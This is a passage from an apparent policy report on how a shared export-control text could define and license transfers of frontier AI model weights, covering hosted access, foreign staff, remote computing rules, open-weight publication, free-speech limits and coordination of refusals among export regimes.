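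An exemption for encrypted files also needs a rule about keys. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), anyone who uses "access information," such as a password or decryption key, to release technology needs the same permission as they would to export it. Without such a rule, a company could store an encrypted file abroad and then email the key to a buyer.

### Employing foreign engineers

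The American deemed-export rule treats a release of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. If the law classed weights as object code, a foreign engineer in California could work with them without a license, whereas the developer might need one if they were classed as technology. Drafters who class weights as technology to avoid the retail exemption for software, as in the sample entry above, therefore also make them subject to the deemed-export rule, at least in the United States.

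*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says that direct access to weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on weights alone would hardly affect ordinary users, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government.

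Employees can also receive controlled information by using a model. Developers run new models internally before release, often without the safeguards of the public version. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* warns that a foreign employee who draws controlled technical data out of such a model may be receiving a deemed export. It recommends technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use. For an AI developer, a plan would include logs of internal model use, staff screening and regular audits. A shared text could exempt foreign employees who work under such a plan. The exemption would apply equally to French and Indian developers, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule exempted permanent staff only if the employer was from the United States or a partner country.

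### The dispute over hosted access

For most of cloud computing's history, the US government has told companies that it is a service and not an export. BIS gave this view in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) found that export regulations did not apply to the service of renting out computing capacity itself, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2011 BIS found that a cloud provider needed no deemed-export license for foreign administrators who maintain its systems. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, explains that BIS does not generally regard the provider as the exporter of data that customers put on its servers.

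Of the three opinions, the 2014 one covers the case closest to hosted AI. A company asked about an online store whose customers use software on the provider's server instead of downloading it. BIS found that this was not an export of software, even when the users were foreign government agencies and the program was restricted encryption software (*Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, 2014). Some of those agencies would have needed a license to download the same program. DeButts (2014) concluded that the opinions together showed how cloud companies could serve foreigners without export authorization.

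BIS did leave some room for control. A provider that sends a customer unpublished manuals, or advises the customer on using the system, may be exporting technology. Americans also need a license for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. In the 2014 opinion, BIS added that "there may be export of technology" when someone uses software in the cloud, but did not explain when.

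That remark may be the part of the three opinions that best supports the government. An online spreadsheet returns the customer's own data in a new form, whereas a frontier model can return technical information that the customer never had. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 also said it could not see what its customers were running, but an AI developer can record every request.

#### The letter's theory

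The Commerce Department did not rely on that argument in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. It required a license for any "release of the model" to a foreign person and treated ordinary use through an app or API as such a release.

Under the American regulations, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code in speech or writing. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that hosted access to a model is not a release, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. The essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

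The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, since a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to copy some of the model's abilities. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, from which engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code with great effort. The regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is weaker support for the view that access by users abroad is not an export, because sending object code out of the country is one. The stronger argument for those users is that hosted access sends out only answers.

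Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, summarizes the broader case for the government, which is that export controls have always applied to intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for some control on models, but it does not show that using a model on someone else's server is an export.

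#### The Remote Access Security Act

The US House of Representatives passed a bill on 12 January 2026 that would settle much of the question by letting BIS regulate "remote access" in addition to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) gives the vote as 369 to 22.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from a different location, where the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, so a provider with careless checks could be in breach. The Act's sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but the wording would also cover a hosted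 model if the model were a controlled item.

Mayer Brown's lawyers see the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power, since Congress would otherwise have no reason to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes confirm an existing power to remove doubt. Congress has also tolerated the deemed-export rule for years, which a court might take as a sign that BIS has some freedom to define an export.

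The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense package, and the act is not among them. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

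No court has ruled on the question either. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, argued that no existing control classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. The company dropped its suit after the government lifted the order, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

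The definition of release and the three opinions, which BIS still has on its website, favor the narrower view, but a court might defer to the government on national security. Drafters who want to control hosted access should therefore name it as a separate act with its own conditions, because a text that used only "export" or "release" would reproduce the American dispute in every country that adopted it.

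States can also restrict access to hosted models without changing the definition of an export. American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. However, the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials," and a model's answers could arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review.

### Fine-tuning for a foreign customer

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy that stays on the developer's servers. This looks like a service under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion. If the customer then downloads the new weights, the developer has made an ordinary export. If the developer's engineers also teach the customer how to choose data and run the training, they may be exporting technical assistance.

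A rule based only on the location of the weights would miss fine-tuning done on the provider's own servers. Suppose a foreign navy uploads its submarine recordings and gets access to a version of the model that recognizes submarines. The navy would have much of the benefit of a specialized military model, although no controlled file had left the provider's country. The American rule on knowingly assisting weapons programs would not apply, because it concerns missiles and chemical or biological weapons. A shared text could require a license for fine-tuning when the provider knows that the customer wants the model for an item on a control list. This requirement is easier to apply than a duty to judge every conversation, because providers can inspect training data.

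### Supplying computing power

A foreign company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully import the chips.

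The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used license conditions against this practice. A January 2026 rule on certain advanced chips required applicants to list remote users who were located in, or whose parent companies were based in, eight places, including China, Iran and Russia (BIS, 2026). The condition applied only when an exporter needed a license.

The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further. An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips are going to any data center outside the United States that provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries whose companies fall under the rule. BIS adds up the capacity those companies receive across linked data centers that share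 work, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's computing between buildings.

The limit covers projects far smaller than training a frontier model, including running existing models. According to the National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or four racks of the newer GB300 type, would exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much computing power a year without a license. At the chip speeds in the draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues, a customer renting capacity exactly at the limit would need about two weeks to perform 10^24 training operations and about four years to reach 10^26.

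#### Who has to get the license

BIS applied the control to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. It classed switching the chips to a prohibited use as a transfer within a foreign country. A Malaysian data center that lawfully bought chips for local customers must therefore apply for a license if it later begins renting large amounts of capacity to a Chinese company, even though no chip has moved.

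According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the license requirement applies to anyone who holds the hardware or is responsible for it, including operators that did not import it and foreign data centers that belong to American companies. Operators that already provide enough capacity to need a license have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one if they want to continue.

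Chip sellers must obtain a data center's checks on its own customers, including checks on indirect ownership, and be able to show them to BIS. If the data center refuses or cannot provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a license is also necessary when a permitted customer uses the rented capacity to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries. The rule could therefore cover some hosted access to models that run on American chips abroad, although no control list includes the models themselves.

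BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems," such as programs that suggest products in an online shop or videos on a social network. Data centers may provide any amount of computing for these systems if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The systems must only rank, filter or suggest existing products, services or content, not generate new content. The exemption depends on what the computing is used for, which outsiders find hard to check because the same chips can run a recommender system at one time and train a language model at another.

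#### The five countries and the threats

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Companies based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. National Law Review reports that BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement when reviewing applications.

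In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It could put the foreign companies involved on its Entity List of restricted parties or temporarily ban exports to them.

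Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology only four days before the rule took effect. The threat of punishment may make other governments check data centers more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to report less of what they find. A shared text would work better if it committed each member to check data centers in its own territory.

#### What a control on models could borrow

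Export controls could usefully include duties that continue after delivery. For example, a country could let a developer store weights in a foreign data center on condition that any later service above a set volume to specified companies counts as a new transfer and needs a license. A company's headquarters and ownership are also easier to check than the nationality of individual users.

However, this approach has a large gap because it covers only items that have already left the country. The National Law Review notes that the rule does not by its terms cover data centers inside the United States, since their chips have not been exported. An equivalent control on weights would restrict a model on a server in Malaysia but let the same customers use the same model on a server in Virginia.

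Other states would also find the rule hard to copy, because few of them claim jurisdiction over goods abroad as the United States does. WilmerHale doubts that even American law clearly authorizes every part of the rule. BIS had advocated the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power.

A further problem is that BIS says part of the prohibition is not new. It now reads a 2023 rule as having already covered data centers where a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the computing power, and it wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Many of them had reasonably relied on the old opinions, so a shared text should specify the date from which any control on remote use applies.

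### When an answer contains controlled technology

Whether a model's answer counts as an export is a separate question from whether access to the model does. Someone who emails a foreigner an unpublished design for a listed radar component exports technology, whether a person or a machine wrote the design. According to Just Security, the same text is just as controlled when a model produces it. Professor Rozenshtein raises the possibility that outputs that help people carry out cyber attacks could be controlled too. The Commerce Department's June letter concerned the models as a whole and did not identify any particular answers.

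A model's answer contains controlled technology if it is specific enough to meet a control list entry and the information is not already published. A general explanation of how radar works would not qualify, but detailed instructions for reaching a listed performance level could, unless they only repeated a textbook. Whether the provider then needs a license depends on the recipient's country.

Researchers at the Law Reform Institute, who wrote the Just Security article, worked with an expert on US arms export rules to test models from four leading American developers. They asked direct questions about several categories of military equipment and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that the law would probably control in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, or measure how often such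 answers occurred. The results show that the legal problem exists but not how much a foreign weapons program would gain.

Just Security gives three reasons why developers may not be able to claim that answers based on public training data count as published. A model may combine scattered public facts into instructions that never existed in one place. Military export rules recognize only certain forms of publication, so information on a public website does not always qualify. Finally, answering one user does not publish the information to the world.

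The Just Security article treats the developer that runs the model as the exporter, because the developer decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2009 opinion that the user of a cloud service, not the provider, is responsible for exporting the results. The difference may be that an ordinary cloud customer supplies the program and the data, whereas an AI developer supplies the model that creates the information. If the article is right, a developer could face civil penalties even when a user tricked the model into answering.

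Applying this rule to each conversation would be impractical. Experts can spend hours deciding whether one document contains controlled technology, and the developer would also need to know the user's nationality and location. Refusing every question near a listed subject would block a great deal of ordinary engineering and research. Just Security recommends concentrating on the most sensitive subjects and basing the government's expectations of developers on the level of danger. It also recommends that officials consider whether foreign models give the same answers.

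A shared text can follow most of that advice. It could control an answer only if an existing list entry covers its content, and let providers meet their duty by maintaining agreed safeguards for a short list of subjects. A single controlled answer would then not make the whole model a controlled item, but a provider that did nothing about repeated requests for weapon designs would still be liable.

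### A broad or a narrow definition

A narrow definition would cover moving weights, giving someone the means to unlock them, and sharing controlled know-how. It fits existing law, and the Chinese draft and the AI Diffusion Rule both left out ordinary hosted access. Providers could comply without identifying every user. However, a foreign intelligence service could still use a hosted model from its own offices to find software flaws, and a rival laboratory could collect the model's answers for distillation.

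A broad definition would treat any foreign use as an export. It would address those dangers directly, but it depends on the provider knowing which users are foreign, which Anthropic could not establish at short notice in June. With more time, a provider could ask for passports, as some banks do. That would still miss the many users who reach models through other companies' products and never deal with the developer. People can also borrow accounts or submit false documents.

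Checks are more realistic for organizations. The Commerce Department's late-June exemption for trusted partners covered a limited set of companies, and a provider can verify a few hundred of those. The remote-access rule will require data centers to make similar checks on business customers. Even BIS's restriction on services for missile programs depends on where the work takes place, not on the workers' nationality.

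A broad definition would also give allies more reason to build their own models, as South Korea's AI policy chief has urged. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, predicts the same push in Europe. British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, have announced plans for a fully sovereign frontier model. Singapore's national program already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model family.

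The best compromise is a narrow definition of export with a limited control on hosted access beside it. The following text would suit the sample entry:

> A person exports 'weights' by (a) sending or carrying them out of a member's territory, in any form; (b) storing them outside that territory, unless they stay encrypted and nobody there can decrypt them; or (c) giving a person abroad a key or password that opens them. Giving an employee access to 'weights' inside a member's territory is not an export if the employer follows an approved technology control plan. Letting a person use a model without receiving its 'weights' is not an export either, but the provider needs a license if it knows that (a) the customer is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a destination that the members have listed, and its use exceeds a volume that they have set; or (b) the customer will use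 or fine-tune the model to develop an item on the control list, or to attack computer systems. A model's answer is "technology" only if another entry covers its content.

The volume limit for hosted access targets distillation, which requires very large numbers of answers, and does not affect most small customers. Governments would have to set it in a unit that providers already record, such as tokens per month, and count linked accounts together. Paragraph b has no volume limit because a few answers might be enough for an attack. "Knows" should include awareness of a high probability, as in American law, so that a provider cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

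Neither this text nor a control on nationality would stop a careful spy with a false identity and a small account, and the nationality control would inconvenience millions of other users.

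## Exempting published research and open-weight models

A control has no effect on an exempt item, however well it defines "export". The regimes' control lists contain general notes that exempt published information, basic research and some widely sold software. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights, so the exemption for published information can cover the transfer a state most wants to stop.

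### The standard exemptions

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines technology or software as "in the public domain" when it has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a developer can own its weights and they can still qualify for the exemption. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 clearly qualifies because its developer, Z.ai, released it in June 2026 under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and pass on the files.

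Other open-weight models come with conditions on who may use them or pass them on. In 2024 Microsoft told the Commerce Department that a model counts as published under American rules only if it is available "without limitation on distribution," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). On that reading, a developer that sets no conditions would keep the exemption but could lose it by trying to keep its model away from a few dangerous users.

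The second exemption covers "basic scientific research," meaning work done mainly to learn fundamental principles rather than to achieve a specific practical aim. A frontier model is a commercial product, so its weights would almost never qualify. The exemption matters more for unpublished findings that researchers share, such as a university researcher's explanation to a foreign colleague of why large networks learn at all. A company's method for faster training has a practical aim and would not qualify, although it becomes exempt once the company publishes it. The Wassenaar list grants the research exemption only to technology, so the exemption would not cover weights if drafters classed them as software.

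The sample entry classes weights as technology, so the third exemption, for software sold at retail, would not apply to them. Wassenaar members have already withdrawn that exemption for encryption software. But neither of the list's general notes on technology and software withdraws the public-domain exemption for any entry, so a control on publication would be a new step for the Arrangement.

An entry that controls publication would also conflict with many other texts. An older version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list, kept online by the Federation of American Scientists, exempts public-domain information and basic research, and the Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2023) defines the same two phrases. Global Affairs Canada's guide repeats the Wassenaar wording. Unless the entry explicitly overrides these notes, a country that copies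 both will release the item from control again.

### Publication as a transfer

A developer that wants to send unpublished weights to a laboratory in a country the members distrust needs a license. If it instead posts the weights on a public website, the laboratory can download them the same day, and the developer can argue that they are now exempt.

The exemption made more sense for written information than it does for model weights. Someone who reads a published paper on radar still has to design and build the radar, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough chips.

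The wording also leaves unclear whether the act of publishing is exempt. The definition covers information that "has been made available," so on a strict reading the first upload exports an unpublished item, and only later copies are exempt. An American official would have trouble enforcing that reading, because the US exclusion for published information also protects free access to information, as Harvard Law Review explains. Other states could read the same words more strictly, so a shared text should say whether the first upload is exempt.

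### Three ways to write the exemption

Drafters can exempt all open weights, exempt only weights that are already public, or require a license to publish models above a threshold.

| What a developer does | Exempt all open weights | Exempt only weights already public | License publication above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sends unpublished frontier weights to one foreign buyer** | License | License | License |
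| **Posts a new frontier model for anyone to download** | Free | License, if posting counts as an export | License, if the model reaches the threshold |
| **Passes on weights that became public last year** | Free | Free | Free |

#### Exempting all open weights

The AI Diffusion Rule took this approach. The case for it is that open models benefit people outside the largest companies. A 2024 report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, found that widely available weights bring less wealthy organizations into AI research and reduce the market control of a few large developers. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions currently pose a greater risk to innovation and liberty than open models pose to security.

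Defenders also use open models. In July 2026 Nvidia started an alliance with Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and others, arguing that security teams need AI they can inspect and run on their own machines. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia also sells more chips when more people run their own models.

A full exemption would leave governments with no prepared response to the first dangerous open model. It would also let a company that has been refused an export license deliver the model anyway by publishing its weights. Few companies would give away a product worth billions of dollars to do this, but a state-funded developer might not need the revenue.

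#### Exempting only weights that are already public

China's October draft takes this approach but softens it with automatic licenses for new open-source releases. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that the practical meaning of those licenses was unclear, and that compliance duties could delay or prevent Chinese companies' work with global cloud providers. In the opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a sign that Beijing is allowing the flow of models while showing that it could stop it.

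This approach accounts for the fact that nobody can recall a published file, but it rewards companies for rushing to publish before the controls take effect, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) noted of the Chinese draft. A multilateral version would make this worse, because members take months or years to turn an agreed entry into law, and a company with offices in several countries could publish from the slowest one. A single start date for all members would close that loophole, but companies could still rush to publish before that date.

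#### Licensing the act of publishing

The third option is to control publication itself, with its own test. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews mean little unless the government can keep models that fail them off the market, including open-weight models. It disputes the common objection that a ban cannot be enforced because people share published weights worldwide within minutes, comparing it to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

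The objection is strong against a ban on downloading but weaker against a license requirement before release, when one identifiable company holds the only copies. It still applies in full to developers in countries that have not joined.

Just Security has published a broader case against export controls on open models, which argues that such controls are porous and likely to hurt innovation and American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release. A capability threshold does much the same thing and adds a legal duty, whereas a compute threshold would require licenses for large models regardless of what they can do.

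Licensing above a capability threshold is the best of the three options for a shared text. Most open releases would never reach the threshold, and members would have a rule in place before the first one did.

### Controls after release

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Khawam is a former State Department lawyer who now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute.

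Existing controls suggest several such points. One is cloud hosting. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer a published model to its customers, and that hosts range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. A government could require hosts to refuse certain customers even though the weights are free. Another is private improvement. If a company fine-tunes a published model and keeps the new weights unpublished, an entry can cover them. A third is computing power, which the American remote-access rule of November 2026 already restricts for companies from China and other listed countries.

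A model needs far less hardware to run than to train. A model with two trillion parameters takes up one terabyte when compressed to half a byte per parameter. A single server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough to run the model for a small group of users. The remote-access rule applies above roughly 333 of those chips, or more than 40 such servers. Hardware controls can therefore hinder a company that wants to serve millions of customers or train a successor, but they would hardly affect a small team of hackers or an intelligence agency, and governments may worry more about those users.

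Khawam's argument still partly holds, because finding flaws in thousands of programs at once does take a great deal of computing. But the decision made before release becomes more important, because no later control reaches every user.

### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require government permission before publishing. If model weights are speech, requiring a license to publish them is a prior restraint.

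Legal scholars disagree about whether model weights are protected speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on sending weights regulates what they do rather than anything they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a strong claim to be "pure speech." Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law.

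The closest precedent is a challenge that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought in the 1990s against a rule requiring a license to post encryption source code online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing took place. The precedent is also limited because other mathematicians could read Bernstein's code, whereas nobody can read a frontier model's weights. Legion LegalTech raised a related argument about Fable 5 in the lawsuit it later dropped.

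Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. American law already has a model for such protections. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court promptly if it wanted to stop a film, and to carry the burden of proof there.

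These procedural safeguards are harder to apply to weights. A court that wrongly allows a film to be shown does limited harm, but the release of a dangerous model cannot be undone. A short deadline that favors the publisher is therefore risky, especially if testers need several weeks to remove a model's safeguards and measure what it can do. The government would also have to prove the danger with test questions that it wants to keep secret. Good procedure might not be enough if the courts decided that weights are pure speech, because the government would then have to justify the restriction itself.

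Vagle's advice still makes sense for a shared text, including for members with less strict constitutions. Many leading developers are American, so the other members would lose much of the control if a US court struck down the American version. Closed hearings can protect the test questions, and a missed deadline can send the case to a judge instead of releasing the model automatically.

### Foreign models and a control that only some suppliers join

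According to the US testing center CAISI, the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trailed the frontier by about eight months in May 2026 and about six in July. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. One leaderboard is weaker evidence than a full evaluation, but this result suggests that the gap may be smaller than six months in some skills.

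These models are also in wide use. According to the National Law Review:

- Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a large platform that passes requests to many models, in mid-2026.
- Alibaba's Qwen family had passed one billion downloads by July 2026, and about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, started from it.
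- A US government evaluation found that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so 61 percent is not China's share of all AI use. Download figures count files rather than people. The share of derivative models is probably the best guide to influence, because developers who have built on Qwen would have to redo that work to switch to another model.

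If the United States and its allies required licences for publication and China did not, the control would affect few important models at first, because the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older ones. It would mainly affect companies such as Mistral in France, whose best model the National Law Review describes as strong but short of the frontier. Foreign customers might also see it as a reason to avoid American suppliers, adding to those they already have. An article in Lawfare describes how the June letter to Anthropic pushed buyers toward open and non-American models, and quotes a Japanese laboratory's promise of "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

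Critics of American encryption controls made a similar complaint in the 1990s. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Clinton administration loosened the controls in 1996 after it became clear that they left innocent internet users abroad less secure and weakened American companies. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mostly protects its users, whereas a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

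A partial control could still give defenders time to fix software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to a Mythos model for defensive security work, because it was concerned about the model's ability to exploit such flaws. If a control delayed the release of an open model with the same ability by six months, defenders would have time to fix many of the flaws it would find. The benefit depends on defenders using that time and on foreign laboratories staying behind.

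China would have to take part for the control to last longer. China's draft already gives its ministries a way to review new releases, so a narrow understanding on models that exceed an agreed danger score would not require a new legal system. The two governments would not need to agree about other open models.

### A clause on publication

The following text could be added to the sample entry and the definition of export:

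> Making 'weights' available to the public is an export of them, wherever the server is. The national authority decides on an application to publish within 60 days of receiving the model for testing, and gives written reasons for a refusal. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the applicant may go to court, where the authority must show that the model reaches a 'reference score'. A refusal lapses after six months unless the authority shows this again. 'Weights' that a person publishes without a required license are not "in the public domain", but passing them on is an offense only for someone who knows of the breach. This text does not restrict publishing research that does not include 'weights'.

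The rule on unlicensed releases preserves one point of control after a leak or an illegal upload. Without it, posting the file would make every later copy legal, and a cloud host could offer the model to anyone. The knowledge requirement protects students and hobbyists who download a file in good faith.

The six-month limit roughly matches the lead CAISI measured in July. If a foreign developer lawfully publishes an equally capable model sooner, Note 1 of the sample entry ends the control 30 days later, and the refused applicant can then publish too.

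## Agreeing on licensing, enforcement and mutual review

Two governments can adopt the same list entry, definition of export and exemptions and still make different licensing decisions about the same customer. A list entry only determines when an exporter needs a license. Officials then judge whether the customer is honest, whether the stated use is plausible and how much risk to accept, and the regimes leave that judgment to each state.

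Licensing rules differ even within the EU, where one regulation binds every member. Article 4(3) of the regulation lets each member state require a license when an exporter merely suspects that an unlisted item is meant for a weapons program. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), 15 of the 27 members had adopted this rule by May, 11 had not, and Belgium had adopted it in part. A developer in Vienna who suspects a customer of such plans may therefore need a license when a developer in Berlin with the same suspicion does not.

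### Shared criteria for approval and refusal

In the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), governments promise to refuse an export if they judge that the buyer intends it for chemical or biological weapons, or that there is a "significant risk of diversion." Officials consider whether the buyer has been involved in illegal procurement, whether another government has previously refused an export to the buyer, what role any middlemen play, how good the recipient country's export controls are, and whether the buyer can store the item securely.

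Most of these factors would also suit model weights. The exception is the rule on re-exports, which lets a government approve a sale if the buyer promises to ask before passing the item on. A buyer can copy weights without anyone noticing, so the promise offers little protection unless the exporting country can inspect the buyer's records.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a much firmer test, which requires a country without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities in order to receive the most sensitive items. The group's own account, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), explains that refusals are rare and almost all concern states with nuclear programs outside that system. No international body inspects AI laboratories, so officials would have to rely on their own information.

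Members also lack an agreed list of unacceptable uses. SIPRI notes that treaties give clear guidance on refusing exports for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but that states have never settled which military uses of AI deserve special restriction. Members could probably agree quickly to refuse a model to a suspected bioweapons program, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether to supply an army that wants help choosing targets.

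### Refusal notices and no-undercut rules

If one member refuses an export and another then lets a competitor make the same sale, the refusal has only moved the business to another country. A no-undercut rule commits members not to approve an export that another member has refused, or at least to consult that member first. Three of the regimes handle this differently.

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), how members must report refused exports depends on where the item sits in the dual-use list. For ordinary items, they report refusals twice a year as totals, giving the country of destination and the reason but not the buyer's name. For items in two annexes, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, they report each refusal within 60 days and name the buyer. Another member may still approve the sale, but if it approves an "essentially identical" transaction within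 three years of the refusal, it must tell the others no later than 60 days after the approval.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group require a member to consult another before approving an export the other has refused. The nuclear suppliers have applied this rule to dual-use items since 1992. The Australia Group's rule lasts until the refusal expires or the refusing government withdraws it. It covers essentially identical exports, meaning the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, sold to the same buyer. It does not cover refusals under catch-all controls.

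| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group (dual-use items) | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice of a refusal** | Totals twice a year; individual notices within 60 days for the two sensitive lists | Notices between members | Notices between members, with protection for commercial secrets |
| **Before approving a sale that another member refused** | No duty | Consult the refusing member | Consult the refusing member |
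| **After approving it** | Tell all members within 60 days, for the two sensitive lists only | No separate duty in the group's published account | No separate duty in the guidelines |

None of the three gives the refusing state a veto. Still, Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so even rivals have accepted a duty to consult.

If drafters use the Wassenaar Arrangement, they should put model weights on the Sensitive List, because otherwise other members would not learn which buyer a government had turned away. Putting weights on the Very Sensitive List as well could make standing permissions for allies harder to arrange. Members promise "extreme vigilance" for items on that list, and the United States responded by withdrawing those items from several of its license exceptions, apart from limited exports to the EU, Japan and Canada. BIS explained the change in an archived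 page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*.

### One application in two countries

Suppose that Canada and Italy have both adopted the sample entry, and that a Brazilian company that tests banks' computer systems wants to run a frontier model on its own servers to keep its clients' data private. The model reaches the reference score for finding software flaws, so its Canadian developer applies for a license to send the weights.

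Canadian officials learn from an intelligence report that the company's main shareholder has sold hacking tools to a government under a UN arms embargo. They also find that the company would keep the weights on rented servers shared with other businesses. They refuse the license on 1 May. The company then orders a similar model from an Italian developer, who applies on 1 June. The Italian officials find real contracts with banks and a sensible reason to want the model. They know nothing about the shareholder and approve the export on 1 August.

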